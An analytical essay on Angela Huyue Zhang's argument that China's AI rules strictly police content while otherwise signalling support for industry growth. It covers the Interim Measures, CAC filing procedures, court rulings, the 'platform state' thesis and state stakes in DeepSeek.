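# Angela Huyue Zhang on AI Regulation as Chinese Industrial Policy and State Control

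## Zhang's work and the Chinese rules she interprets

Angela Huyue Zhang is a law professor at the University of Southern California (USC) who studies how the Chinese government regulates technology companies. She argues that the state polices the content artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce, requires little of firms on most other matters, and uses its rules to signal to investors, officials and courts that it wants the industry to grow. She disagrees with the common view among commentators that China's AI rules are a burden on Chinese AI firms.

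She made the case most fully in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, which she circulated in 2024. Zhang concedes that there is evidence for the view she disputes. From late 2021 Chinese regulators wrote some of the world's first binding rules on AI, and analysts warned that the new duties, from content moderation to data protection, could slow Chinese innovation. Investors had also just experienced a sweeping crackdown on Chinese tech companies between 2020 and 2022. Zhang objects that earlier writers focused on what the rules restrict and paid little attention to what they enable.

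### Career and publications

Zhang worked on competition law before she turned to AI. Her doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago analysed the economics of China's Anti-Monopoly Law. She practised law for six years, then taught at King's College London and the University of Hong Kong before moving to USC in 2024 (USC Gould School of Law, *Angela Zhang*, 2024). Her first book, *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021), examines how politics inside the Chinese bureaucracy shapes antitrust enforcement. Her second, *High Wire* (2024), extends this work to how China regulates its large internet platforms. *How China Regulates Tech* (Hendrix, 2024) introduces the book's "dynamic pyramid model", which describes how the main players in Chinese tech policy respond to one another's incentives.

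The 2024 paper on AI grew out of that research, and many of its examples come from e-commerce and online finance. The CV that Zhang (2024) posted that September lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Columbia Journal of Transnational Law*.

Since then Zhang has written mostly about industrial strategy, often in short essays for the commentary site Project Syndicate. The reprints listed on interest.co.nz's *Angela Huyue Zhang* show their range. In October 2024 she argued that lasting Chinese prosperity depends on a return to bottom-up governance. In February 2025 she described the shock caused by DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with cheap and capable models, as a matter of market competition rather than great-power rivalry. Asia Global Institute's *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* (2026) summarises her January 2026 essay, which argues that chronic overproduction makes robots, drones and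 electric cars so cheap that they spread quickly and supply data for training AI. In April 2026 she and a co-author wrote about AI-enabled cyberattacks, and *The global AI threat has arrived* (Zhang, 2026) called for cooperation between the United States, China and other countries.

Her largest recent project is with S. Alex Yang, a professor of management science at London Business School. Yang and Zhang (2026) compare the Chinese government to a platform company. Uber owns few cars and Airbnb owns few homes, yet each sets the terms on which other people trade. The "platform state" similarly leaves most ownership to private entrepreneurs, makes them compete hard, and controls the market around them. Zhang and Yang want to explain why Chinese firms dominate solar panels and batteries while many of them earn very little, and why innovation has continued even though private owners have weak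 legal protection against the state. They discussed both questions on Sinica Podcast's *The Platform State* in 2026.

In a related paper, Zhang calls law the "sixth layer" of China's AI stack, the set of things, such as chips and models, that AI products depend on. On the podcast, she describes regulation as light for generative AI, which produces text and images, but treats physical AI, such as robots and driverless cars, as a different case. This distinction matters when applying her 2024 thesis more widely.

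### The rules

The 2024 paper deals with three sets of national rules. China has since added others, and the list below includes the main ones.

- March 2022, recommendation algorithms: platforms must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and must register algorithms that can influence public opinion.
- January 2023, deepfakes (in Chinese regulatory language, "deep synthesis"): providers must label synthetic media and check users' real identities.
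- August 2023, generative AI: the Interim Measures, which regulators published as a much stricter draft in April 2023, make providers of public services answerable for unlawful content and for the legality of their training data.
- September 2025, labelling: AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry labels, some visible to users and some embedded in the file's metadata.
- January 2026, amended Cybersecurity Law: a new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and also to stronger ethical norms and risk monitoring.
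- April 2026, human-like AI: rules for services that offer sustained emotional interaction, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and four other agencies issued, as a University of Cologne blog reports.

The CAC, China's internet regulator, led on all of these except the amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which came from the national legislature.

Before launch, the provider of an AI service that can shape public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register the algorithm with the CAC. Zhang calls this a licensing requirement and says that no other country had one for generative AI when she wrote. The CAC had already required security assessments for new online news technologies in 2017 and for a wider class of opinion-shaping internet services in 2018, and it introduced algorithm registration with the recommendation rules. Zhang reads this as path dependence, in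 which an agency whose main job is information control kept using the tools it already had.

It is less clear how much effect the early rules had in practice. A Carnegie Endowment study of China's AI policy since 2017 finds that platforms added switches for turning off recommendations, but that many provisions, including a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. According to the study, the rules' lasting effects were the registration system and what officials learned from dealing with AI companies.

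Each of the AI-specific rules addresses one technology or one kind of service. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* contrasts this "vertical" method with the "horizontal" one of the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI systems in general. Chinese lawyers call this the "small-incision" approach. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, it lets regulators adjust as the technology changes, while existing statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information provide the legal foundation.

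### The missing AI law

China still has no general AI law. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a legislative plan that included sending a draft of one to the legislature, according to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) expected the targeted rules to lay the groundwork for such a "capstone" law, but the government then postponed the law. In June 2025 members of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, again proposed an AI law, which would include a system for classifying risks and support for innovation, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

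In the latest official statement, on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, told reporters that the government would speed up work on "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the remark and noted that China did not yet have a dedicated national AI statute. The legislature's Standing Committee ended its session three days later. None of the laws it adopted, which are listed in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), dealt with AI, though the committee did ratify an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

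This delay fits Zhang's view that the government is reluctant to burden the industry, and the later Carnegie study also connects it with a turn toward development after 2022. The delay is weak evidence on its own, because officials who expected to regulate strictly might also prefer short rules they can rewrite quickly.

### How a departmental rule differs from a law

Zhang often calls the Interim Measures a "law", but in Chinese legal terms they are a departmental rule. The difference affects what they can do and how strongly they can support her argument.

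The Legislation Law ranks laws passed by the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee above administrative regulations, which the State Council issues. Ministries and agencies such as the CAC issue departmental rules, which rank below both. A departmental rule is supposed to carry out a higher law, regulation or order, and without that basis it may not impose new duties on citizens or companies. It can create only minor penalties of its own. In a suit against a government agency, judges must apply laws and administrative regulations, but they have more freedom with departmental rules, which they treat as a reference.

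The Interim Measures show these limits. For most violations, they direct regulators to the statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those statutes don't cover a violation, officials can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault, and in serious cases they can suspend the service. A general AI law could create new rights and heavier penalties, and it would bind every ministry.

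Zhang adds that a law's rank matters politically. More powerful bodies take part in making a higher-level law, so its adoption gives outsiders better evidence of what the leadership wants. Such a law is also harder to abandon. She cites the trade conflict of 2018 to 2020, when American negotiators pressed China to write its promises on technology transfer and intellectual property into national law. Many central and local agencies and courts would then have to apply those promises, and the government would find it harder to go back on them.

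By that standard, the Interim Measures are a middling signal. Seven central bodies issued them jointly, which suggests real agreement across the government, but they are a departmental rule and explicitly provisional. Zhang accepts part of this objection. She writes that because many of the AI measures are only interim, their value as a commitment is "not very strong", and she therefore discounts their value as a signal, especially in the long run.

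### Why officials look upward

Zhang treats even a modest agency rule as evidence of the top leadership's intentions because of how Chinese officials get and keep their jobs. Superiors appoint, assess and promote them through a hierarchy that the Communist Party controls, and the centre delegates agencies their authority. Officials therefore answer far more to the leadership than to voters or independent courts. Judges also work under Party oversight, and the leadership expects their rulings to fit central policy. Zhang quotes a saying among Chinese lawyers that law decides small cases and politics decides big ones.

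Her main example is the consumer internet. While the leadership was promoting innovation, antitrust officials rarely challenged mergers between tech companies, and the penalties they imposed were too light to deter anyone. When the leadership's priorities changed in late 2020, regulators in banking, antitrust, data security and education all moved against the same companies.

Zhang also stresses that Chinese agencies have separate missions and often send conflicting messages. She attaches so much importance to a finished rule because several agencies have had to settle their differences before issuing it, and officials elsewhere can see from it which side prevailed.

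Policy documents can matter as much as legal ones in such a system. China Money Network's *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidance calling for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response for AI, and for wider use of AI in industry. The guidance is not a statute, but officials whose careers depend on the Party leadership still have strong reason to act on it.

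Upward accountability also makes Zhang's thesis harder to test. If enforcement depends on what top leaders want at the time, the same rules can be enforced leniently one year and severely the next. A close reading of the Interim Measures therefore cannot settle how strict Chinese AI regulation is, and the later actions of regulators and courts are better evidence.

### What the Party wants from AI

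Zhang bases her legal argument on the premise that the Chinese Communist Party, which does not win power in competitive elections, seeks legitimacy from economic growth, social stability and nationalism. AI affects all three, and it can help with one while threatening another.

Technology that lets people share information threatens stability by making it easier for them to organise against the government. In April 2018, Chinese app stores temporarily removed Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, for circulating inappropriate content. ByteDance blamed its algorithms, which picked stories by popularity and user preference, regardless of quality or truth. The authorities ordered changes, including human oversight, to bring the content into line with socialist values. Zhang considers the fear of losing control over public discourse the major driver of China's early AI rules. But AI also improves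 surveillance, which helps the state stop unrest before it spreads.

Concerns about growth and nationalism more consistently favour leniency. The government makes AI policy, invests in AI firms, supplies them with data and buys their products, so strict regulation would damage its own projects. When the Interim Measures appeared in 2023, the economy was weak and American export controls were cutting Chinese firms off from advanced chips. In Zhang's judgement, job losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy did not yet seriously threaten political stability, so the leadership could leave them for later.

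She argues that these pressures lead to a "bifurcated approach" that combines strict control of information with industry-friendly regulation of everything else. The 2024 paper describes only these two tracks. Three aims (growth, information control and technological self-reliance) fairly summarize what she says across several works, including later ones, but the 2024 paper does not present them as a list. Its opening argument treats the chip controls mainly as a reason for Beijing to regulate gently.

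Self-reliance becomes central to Zhang's work in 2026. In The Innovator's interview *Angela Zhang On How China Emulates Platform Companies*, she calls AI sovereignty the "endgame" of Chinese policy. Her evidence is that the state's National AI Fund took a stake of under 0.3% in DeepSeek, yet was the only outside investor in that funding round with a vote. Zhang infers that the government wants DeepSeek to adapt its models to Chinese chips, which would raise demand for those chips and help their makers improve. In *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*, Zhang (2026) similarly rejects the idea that the state was simply backing a national champion. She presents this as her own interpretation and acknowledges that the public learns very little about how the fund uses its vote.

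## How Zhang says Chinese law promotes the AI industry

Zhang's argument rests on a theory of why people obey the law. Two familiar explanations are that they fear punishment and that they feel a duty to authorities they consider fair. The American legal scholar Richard McAdams added a third explanation in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), and Zhang applies it to China in her 2024 paper.

McAdams argues that laws change behaviour in two ways that don't depend on punishment. First, they help people coordinate. Drivers mostly want to use the same side of the road as everyone else, so once a law sets the side, they keep to it even when no police are around. Game theorists call such an obvious shared choice a focal point. Second, laws give people information. When a legislature passes one, outsiders learn something about what powerful groups want and adjust their plans.

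### Why this matters more in China

Policy often overrides law in China, especially where the law is vague, so people read any change in a legal text for clues about what the leadership wants. Zhang argues that they read omissions the same way, using the variable interest entity (VIE) as her example.

Chinese internet companies wanted foreign capital, but Chinese law restricted foreign investment in their sector. They got round the restriction with variable interest entities (VIEs). Foreign investors buy shares in an offshore holding company, usually in a tax haven such as the Cayman Islands. The holding company sets up a Chinese subsidiary, and a separate company that runs the business agrees by contract to pass its profits to that subsidiary. The foreign investors get the earnings without owning the business. Almost all Chinese tech firms raised money overseas this way, and for two decades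 the government neither approved the structure nor banned it.

In 2015 the Ministry of Commerce proposed a Foreign Investment Law with stricter controls on VIEs. The final law, adopted in 2019, left those controls out, and many investors and lawyers concluded that the government meant to tolerate the structure. The omission was informative because the ministry had earlier proposed the controls. But it was a weak promise, since the government gave up nothing and could still ban VIEs later.

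Zhang also thinks legislation is a more credible signal than a policy statement, because the bargaining involved makes it harder to produce. The first draft of China's E-Commerce Law, released in 2017, had eight detailed provisions on data protection. Tech firms lobbied hard, and most of the provisions disappeared. Zhang reads the lenient final law as a sign that growth had priority.

Her remaining reason is that Chinese officials use new rules to launch campaigns, a practice that descends from Mao-era mass movements. A campaign breaks bureaucratic routine by making the current priority clear to every office. Officials and judges who act quickly show their loyalty, and companies that cooperate gain policy support and some protection from regulators. The tech crackdown began this way in November 2020, with two sets of draft rules on online lending and platform monopolies. Zhang argues that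 the AI rules use the same method to promote an industry.

### From the draft to the final Interim Measures

Her main textual evidence is the difference between the generative AI rules the CAC proposed in April 2023 and the version it issued with six other bodies that July.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | No explicit exemption for research or internal use | Only services offered to the public in China |
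| Accuracy | Providers must ensure that output is true and accurate | Providers must take reasonable measures |
| Illegal output | Providers must retrain the model within three months | No deadline |
| Misuse by customers | Providers must suspend or end the service, even for breaches of commercial or social ethics | Providers may warn customers or limit functions, and only illegal acts count |
| Customer data | No profiling of users | Ban on profiling removed |

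The change on accuracy matters most for liability. Under the draft, a false answer alone could have put a provider in breach. Zhang reads the final text as closer to a negligence standard, under which a provider is at fault only if it fails to take reasonable care. Dropping the deadline also spared companies a potentially huge expense, because large models are expensive to train.

The final text did not relax the rules on political content. Providers must still uphold "core socialist values", and services that can influence public opinion still need a security assessment. On other subjects, the final text mostly repeats existing law. For example, it forbids providers from infringing intellectual property when they process training data, but leaves courts or later legislation to define infringement.

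Zhang thinks these changes reassured investors. The crackdown had wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of Chinese tech companies, youth unemployment had passed 20%, and the CAC's early interest in AI had made investors warier still. They took the softer text as a sign that the officials who wanted AI to grow had prevailed over those who wanted tight control. Agencies and courts got a similar message, because the measures call for a cautious and tolerant approach to regulation, and an official who took a harsh line would be going against the central government.

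Her evidence that regulators acted on the message is fairly good. Eleven firms received approval to launch on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect, and more than 40 models and applications had approval by January 2024. Lawyers told Zhang that from late 2023 many firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. But Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, counted 238 Chinese models in January 2024. Many of the unapproved ones probably served businesses and needed no approval, but slow approvals would also produce a gap between the two counts.

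Zhang has less evidence about investors. She shows what the drafters conceded but gives no figures on whether investment in AI rose afterwards. Regulators may also ask for more in a first draft than they expect to get, in which case the softening is weaker evidence that their priorities changed.

The rules also became stricter after the 2023 text. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026* describes Chinese regulation as "increasingly detailed and prescriptive in practice", with technical standards that cover the whole life cycle of generative AI. According to the University of Cologne blog, the April 2026 rules on human-like AI treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. Those rules cover only one kind of service, but they are hard to reconcile with Zhang's 2024 judgement that China's recent AI legislation offered the public little protection.

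### Five kinds of coordination

The final measures also contain provisions that promote the industry directly. Zhang links them to *juguo*, the "whole of society" approach in which the state enlists agencies, companies, universities and local governments to pursue one technological goal. The approach comes from the planned economy, faded after market reforms began in the late 1970s, and returned around 2019 as rivalry with the United States grew. Zhang finds five kinds of coordination in the measures.

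The measures require each responsible ministry to supervise generative AI within its own field. The final version also cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a legal basis, which gives the science ministry a firmer role alongside the CAC.

The measures also encourage companies, universities and industry associations to work together. Central and local governments had set up more than 190 AI industry alliances by the end of 2019. The leading one has over 500 members, and officials from the CAC and the economic ministries help run it. Zhang cites a study of 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022, which found that more than half came from partnerships with leading universities and research institutes.

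Chinese developers most lack data and computing power. Only about 1.5% of websites are in Chinese, compared with 56% in English, and the large Chinese platforms block outsiders from collecting their content. The measures therefore call for public training datasets and shared computing resources. By late August 2023, the Beijing government had released 59 datasets from 26 organisations. In 2024, at least 17 city governments promised to give start-ups vouchers for computing time.

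The measures endorse a Chinese role in writing international AI rules. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, one day after the United States tightened its chip restrictions. Zhang doubts that China will have much influence, because the G7, the OECD and other bodies that lead in setting AI rules exclude it.

Local governments also use legislation to promote the AI industry. Shenzhen passed the first local AI legislation in August 2022, and Shanghai followed that year. Both cities require risk assessments for high-risk AI but don't explain how to decide what is high-risk, so Zhang considers the requirement largely a formality. Ma (2024), in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, reaches the compatible conclusion that central rules mix restriction with support, while local rules support the industry.

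The dates weaken the causal part of Zhang's argument, because the alliances, the university partnerships and the Shenzhen and Shanghai laws all came before the Interim Measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise finds that central and local initiatives mobilised ministries, local governments and tech firms in an earlier phase of AI policy, partly modelled on China's success with 5G networks. The measures did not start this effort, but they may have confirmed it and discouraged local governments from adding restrictions, which Zhang also expects.

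### The courts

Zhang expects judges to follow the same signals, and gives a copyright case as an example. On 27 November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a picture made with Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model, could be protected by copyright. The court found enough originality in how the plaintiff had chosen and arranged prompts and settings, and compared the model to a camera, a tool that a human author uses. American authorities have usually refused protection to AI-generated images, even where a person put in considerable effort. In an interview, the presiding judge, Zhu Ge, said that recognising copyright would encourage people to create with AI and so help the technology develop.

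The interview supports Zhang's argument because in it a judge openly links a legal conclusion to industrial growth. But she warns that the ruling could backfire. Makers of similar AI images may flood the courts with disputes. Cheap AI content may also discourage human artists and writers, leaving Chinese developers with even less good human work to train on.

It was also a single trial court's ruling, and other judges have been less willing to grant copyright. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, refused copyright to AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the designer could not show enough original input.

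Zhang also wrote in 2024 that nobody had used the new AI laws to hold a Chinese AI firm accountable for infringement. That statement was already out of date by March 2024, the date of the latest events her paper cites. On 8 February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court had found an AI company liable because its website generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The judges drew on the Interim Measures to decide what reasonable care required. The company had given people no way to complain, no warning about infringement and no clear label on the images.

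However, the court awarded only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) of the 300,000 the plaintiff had requested. It declined to order the company to remove Ultraman material from the training data, because the company had used another firm's model. It also reasoned that courts should not burden providers too heavily while the industry is young, which is close to the attitude Zhang attributes to Chinese judges.

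Courts ruled similarly in later cases. In 2024, courts in Hangzhou held a platform liable for letting customers train and share add-on models that reproduced Ultraman, and awarded 30,000 yuan. In a dispute that became public in January 2026, a man sued after a chatbot gave him false information about a university. The Hangzhou Internet Court required proof of fault, found none and dismissed the claim. Chinese AI firms can therefore lose in court, contrary to what Zhang's statement suggested. In these cases, though, they lost only when they had been careless, and they paid little.

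A general AI law could settle many of these questions. Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and other Chinese scholars have proposed one in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft with no official standing. It would specify when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, allow training on copyrighted material in most cases, and protect content made with AI assistance.

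Zhang concludes that lenient rules and courts give Chinese firms a short-term advantage. European companies face fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover under the EU's AI Act, and American ones face lawsuits over copyright, privacy and defamation. She expects the advantage to shrink as Chinese firms expand abroad and have to follow foreign rules.

### The platform state

In 2026 Zhang extended the argument from AI rules to industrial strategy as a whole. She and Yang say the "platform state" follows a pattern of "grow, govern, and guard", which she explained to The Innovator.

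Growing a market means persuading the first buyers and sellers to join. Chinese cities gave electric cars free parking and priority on busy roads, and some organised test drives. Shenzhen now does something similar for humanoid robots. Few customers know how they would use one, so the city is buying robots early, using them to direct traffic and supporting shops where people can try or lease them.

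Governing means setting the terms on which companies deal with one another. Yang and Zhang (2026) write in *The Rise of the Chinese Platform State* that the authorities brought together more than 120 companies, universities and industry groups to agree on common standards for humanoid robots. Guarding comes once an industry has matured, when the state tries to stop data, talent, technology and capital from leaving for rival countries.

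In this later work, Zhang describes law as a "sixth layer" of the AI stack. The description makes most sense for physical AI. A robotaxi company needs permission to use public roads, where its cars collect data that improves the system and helps the company expand. Baidu received China's first permits for fully driverless commercial robotaxis in 2022, and within three years Chinese firms were operating in more than 20 cities.

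Law plays a different role here than in the 2024 paper, where the Interim Measures matter mostly because of what people infer from them. Companies must get driving permits and meet binding standards to operate, whatever anyone infers from those requirements. This makes the later argument easier to check, but it also means evidence about robotaxis does little to confirm the expressive theory.

### The state's stake in DeepSeek

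The state can also steer a company by owning part of it. The National AI Fund began in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan from the third phase of China's semiconductor fund, which was meant to reduce dependence on foreign chips. Zhang compares it with Alibaba, which has invested in several AI labs partly by giving them credits for its cloud service. The labs get computing power, and Alibaba gets customers who find it hard to leave. Zhang thinks the DeepSeek stake works the same way for Chinese chips.

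DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, gave the fund unusual rights. According to TrendForce (2026), other investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and could not sell for five years. The fund invested its 1 billion yuan directly in the company, had a vote, and was free to sell. The news site The Information reported these details from anonymous sources. Reuters said in *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* that it could not immediately verify them.

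Special rights for such a small investor suggest that the fund wanted more than a financial return. Its stake and vote may strengthen DeepSeek's move toward domestic chips, but they can't explain it. Before the deal closed, Zhang reported in her essay that DeepSeek had already worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 models to Huawei's Ascend chips.

DeepSeek's second funding round, in the autumn, complicates her reading further. Zhidongxi (2026), in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光*, relays The Information's report that state investors supplied about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan, up from 2% in the first round. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state-backed institutions each put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan, while the National AI Fund added only 1 billion. The new investors again received no voting rights, as Guo (2026) reports in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！*. Zhang had described the state's investment as a nudge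 more than a source of capital. That description still fits the fund, but state institutions as a group are now financing DeepSeek on a large scale.

### Central direction or competition

Critics object that focusing on Beijing misses what drives Chinese AI, a point Zhang herself raised in 2024. She cites research by the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, who found that much of the progress came from competition among companies and local governments, with too much rivalry between regions and too little national coordination. She concedes that top-down mobilisation doesn't guarantee success, and says she isn't claiming that it works better than the American reliance on markets.

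She then argues that the lack of coordination shows why the central government needs law to bring people together. This reply is weak because no observation could count against her argument if coordination is taken as evidence that law works and disorder as evidence that law is needed.

The platform state is a better answer because it is designed for companies to compete and for many of them to fail. According to the Sinica Podcast, more than 400 makers of electric vehicles have left the market since 2018, and over 140 companies now build humanoid robots. Yang and Zhang accept that the method leads to misguided investment, chronic overcapacity and widespread inefficiency, and that the United States is often better at technological breakthroughs. Zhang adds that most countries couldn't copy this method because it requires a powerful bureaucracy and a huge domestic market.

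The state also directs some technologies more than others. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* finds that state support is heaviest in semiconductors, which need enormous capital, while the government leaves software frameworks to the large tech companies. DeepSeek became famous before it had taken any outside money, so state investment cannot explain its rise.

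Other scholars put more weight on how companies influence the state. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* describes a collaboration in which the government invests, regulates and buys, mostly without coercion. Wu (2025) uses the term "techno-federalism" for a system in which AI changes relations between Beijing and local governments, and private firms become involved in public policymaking. Zhang's own account of the E-Commerce Law supports these scholars. She reads the final text as a signal from the government to the industry, but the industry had lobbied for that text.

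When the state and companies want the same thing, as they did over lenient rules for generative AI, it is hard to tell which is leading. Cases where they disagree are more informative. For instance, Chinese firms badly want Nvidia's H200 chips, but the government has tightly controlled their purchase.

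## The Cyberspace Administration and the conflicts between growth, control and self-reliance

Parts of the Chinese government also want different things from AI. In Zhang's account, the CAC pushes hardest for control, and she explains its behaviour by its origins and the tools it already had.

### An internet regulator with roots in propaganda

Zhang writes that the CAC's predecessor, the State Internet Information Office, belonged to the Communist Party's propaganda department. The CAC takes its authority from the Central Cybersecurity and Information Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The CAC is both a Party organ and a government agency, and its website carries both names. Zhang thinks that this double status and the direct link to the top leadership give it a very unusual position among Chinese regulators.

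The Cyberspace Administration originally handled cybersecurity and information control. It has since become a powerful data regulator, and because internet platforms depend on data, it has been able to extend its oversight to price discrimination, recommendation algorithms and even share offerings. But it shares responsibility for AI with ministries, some of which have the job of promoting the technology.

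When chatbots arrived, the CAC treated them as another source of online content, a field in which Chinese authorities had already issued more than 30 regulations. Officials didn't wait for new rules. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and that summer they got Apple to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's later actions fit Zhang's explanation that it keeps reusing its old tools. Its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts the services that completed the agency's filing procedure in September and October. Three of them run on phones and one offers human-like interaction. The agency has put both kinds of product through the procedure it already used for chatbots.

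### What a developer must do before launch

A company applies through its local CAC office to offer the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion or mobilise people. It submits a security assessment and files details of its algorithm, including a report on its own tests. Zhang cites lawyers who find this assessment stricter than those for ordinary online services because it requires more detail and takes longer. A draft standard from the technical committee TC260 gives criteria for training data and model safety, and most of them concern content.

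Everything the chatbot produces must uphold "core socialist values." In practice, the developer has to show that its model will avoid politically forbidden answers, even when users try to draw them out.

Chatbots also fall under the older deepfake rules, which cover text generation. Under these rules, the law firm Han Kun (2026) notes in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, the company that offers the service and the company that supplies its technology must each make an algorithm filing.

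A company launching a new model files with the national CAC. A company whose product uses an API (a software connection) to call a model that someone else has already filed only registers with the local office, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* explains. Once the product is live, its provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

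Zhang calls this procedure a licence. A company must complete it before launching, so her word is closer to how it works than the official term, *bei'an* or "filing", which sounds like simple notification.

### How much of the bargaining Zhang can show

Zhang reads the final Interim Measures as a compromise between the CAC and three bodies that wanted AI to grow. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) carries out the State Council's 2017 AI plan and houses offices through which 15 departments promote AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) focuses on industrial development. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) coordinates industrial strategy and is so powerful that people call it the mini-State Council. Zhang describes the three as "countervailing forces" against the strict regulation the CAC had proposed.

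Zhang infers this from the documents. The CAC published the April 2023 draft alone, while seven bodies issued the softer final version. The final version also cites a law that MOST oversees. Zhang quotes no internal record and no official who took part, and she writes only that the final text "appears to be" the product of intense negotiations.

The list of signatories is weaker evidence than it looks. It also includes the Ministry of Public Security and the broadcasting regulator, whose work is closer to the CAC's. MIIT had already co-signed the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a joint signature doesn't show that anyone forced a compromise. MOST and the NDRC had not signed those earlier rules, so their signatures fit Zhang's reading better.

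Alternatively, complaints and a weak economy could have persuaded the CAC to soften the generative AI rules with little pressure from other ministries. In September 2023, after businesses and investors had complained, the CAC itself proposed dropping most security assessments for sending data abroad. The documents show that the generative AI rules became softer, but they aren't enough to determine who softened them.

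### Approvals since 2023

Zhang counted more than 40 approvals by January 2024, but that covers only the first few months, and the register is now much larger. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the CAC's totals for the end of 2025, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for last August.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally | Source |
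|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Providers completed 446 national filings in the whole of 2025 and 497 in the first ten months of 2026.

Zhang bases her report of an easing towards local registration on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023. The official record supports a narrower claim. Local registration has grown faster than national filing this year, but it covers products built on a model that has already completed national filing. The developer of that model still has to file with the CAC.

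Local officials now treat filings as an economic achievement, which is good evidence for Zhang's view of the system. In *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026), the Beijing Municipal Government boasts that the city has 30 percent of the country's filed models. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing officials, who are themselves part of the censorship system, gave companies one-on-one guidance and cut the average filing time to two months.

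The totals don't include refusals or applications that companies gave up on, though, so they can't show how many products the procedure keeps off the market.

AI products have become easier to register, but the CAC still controls content, and much of the policing happens after launch. In July 2026 the CAC reported on the first stage of a clean-up campaign against the misuse of AI. It had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The 14,000 products are many times the number on the register.

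### Control against growth

Zhang identifies several ways control makes AI development harder, starting with training data. High-quality Chinese text is scarce online, so developers add foreign material. Baidu, for example, trained its Ernie model partly on English sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Chinese censors have never filtered that text, so a model trained on it is more likely to give politically unacceptable answers.

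Developers correct such answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Companies everywhere use this method to reduce violent or biased output. Chinese companies must also use it for political topics, and Zhang repeats a joke from Chinese tech circles that engineers have to teach machines "not only how to speak, but also how not to speak". The more uncensored text a model has learned from, the more developers have to correct.

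A developer can avoid some of this work by training on text that someone else has filtered. Ten Chinese organisations formed a data alliance in July 2023, and within two months the expanded group had released more than 70 million entries from Chinese internet media, filtered to comply with the law. Zhang presents such projects as a way to ease the data shortage. They also make censorship cheaper, because many companies can share the cost of filtering the text once. But every developer that relies on this data trains on a narrower range of Chinese writing.

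She doesn't estimate how much any of this costs, in money or in model quality.

She also says the CAC's early interventions in AI damaged investor confidence. By 2026 the largest developers had little trouble raising money. Zhipu, a Beijing model developer, raised about HK$31.4 billion in a single share placement in July, Merits & Tree notes. That is weaker evidence about small start-ups, which have fewer lawyers to handle compliance and no stock exchange listing through which to raise money.

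In 2024 Zhang wrote that domestic licensing requirements and the weak economy were leading many Chinese start-ups to look for foreign markets. Control can therefore also work against self-reliance, because some companies leave and the government wants them and their engineers to stay.

### Self-reliance against growth

Writing in 2026, Zhang describes restrictions that keep chips, data, people and companies within China's system. She presents them mainly as the "guard" stage of the platform state. Others tend to ask more about the restrictions' drawbacks.

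In her interview with The Innovator, Zhang comes closest to naming the conflict when she discusses the limits on buying Nvidia's H200 chips. Developers who can't buy the best available chip train more slowly or pay more, but the limits are meant to strengthen the domestic chip industry.

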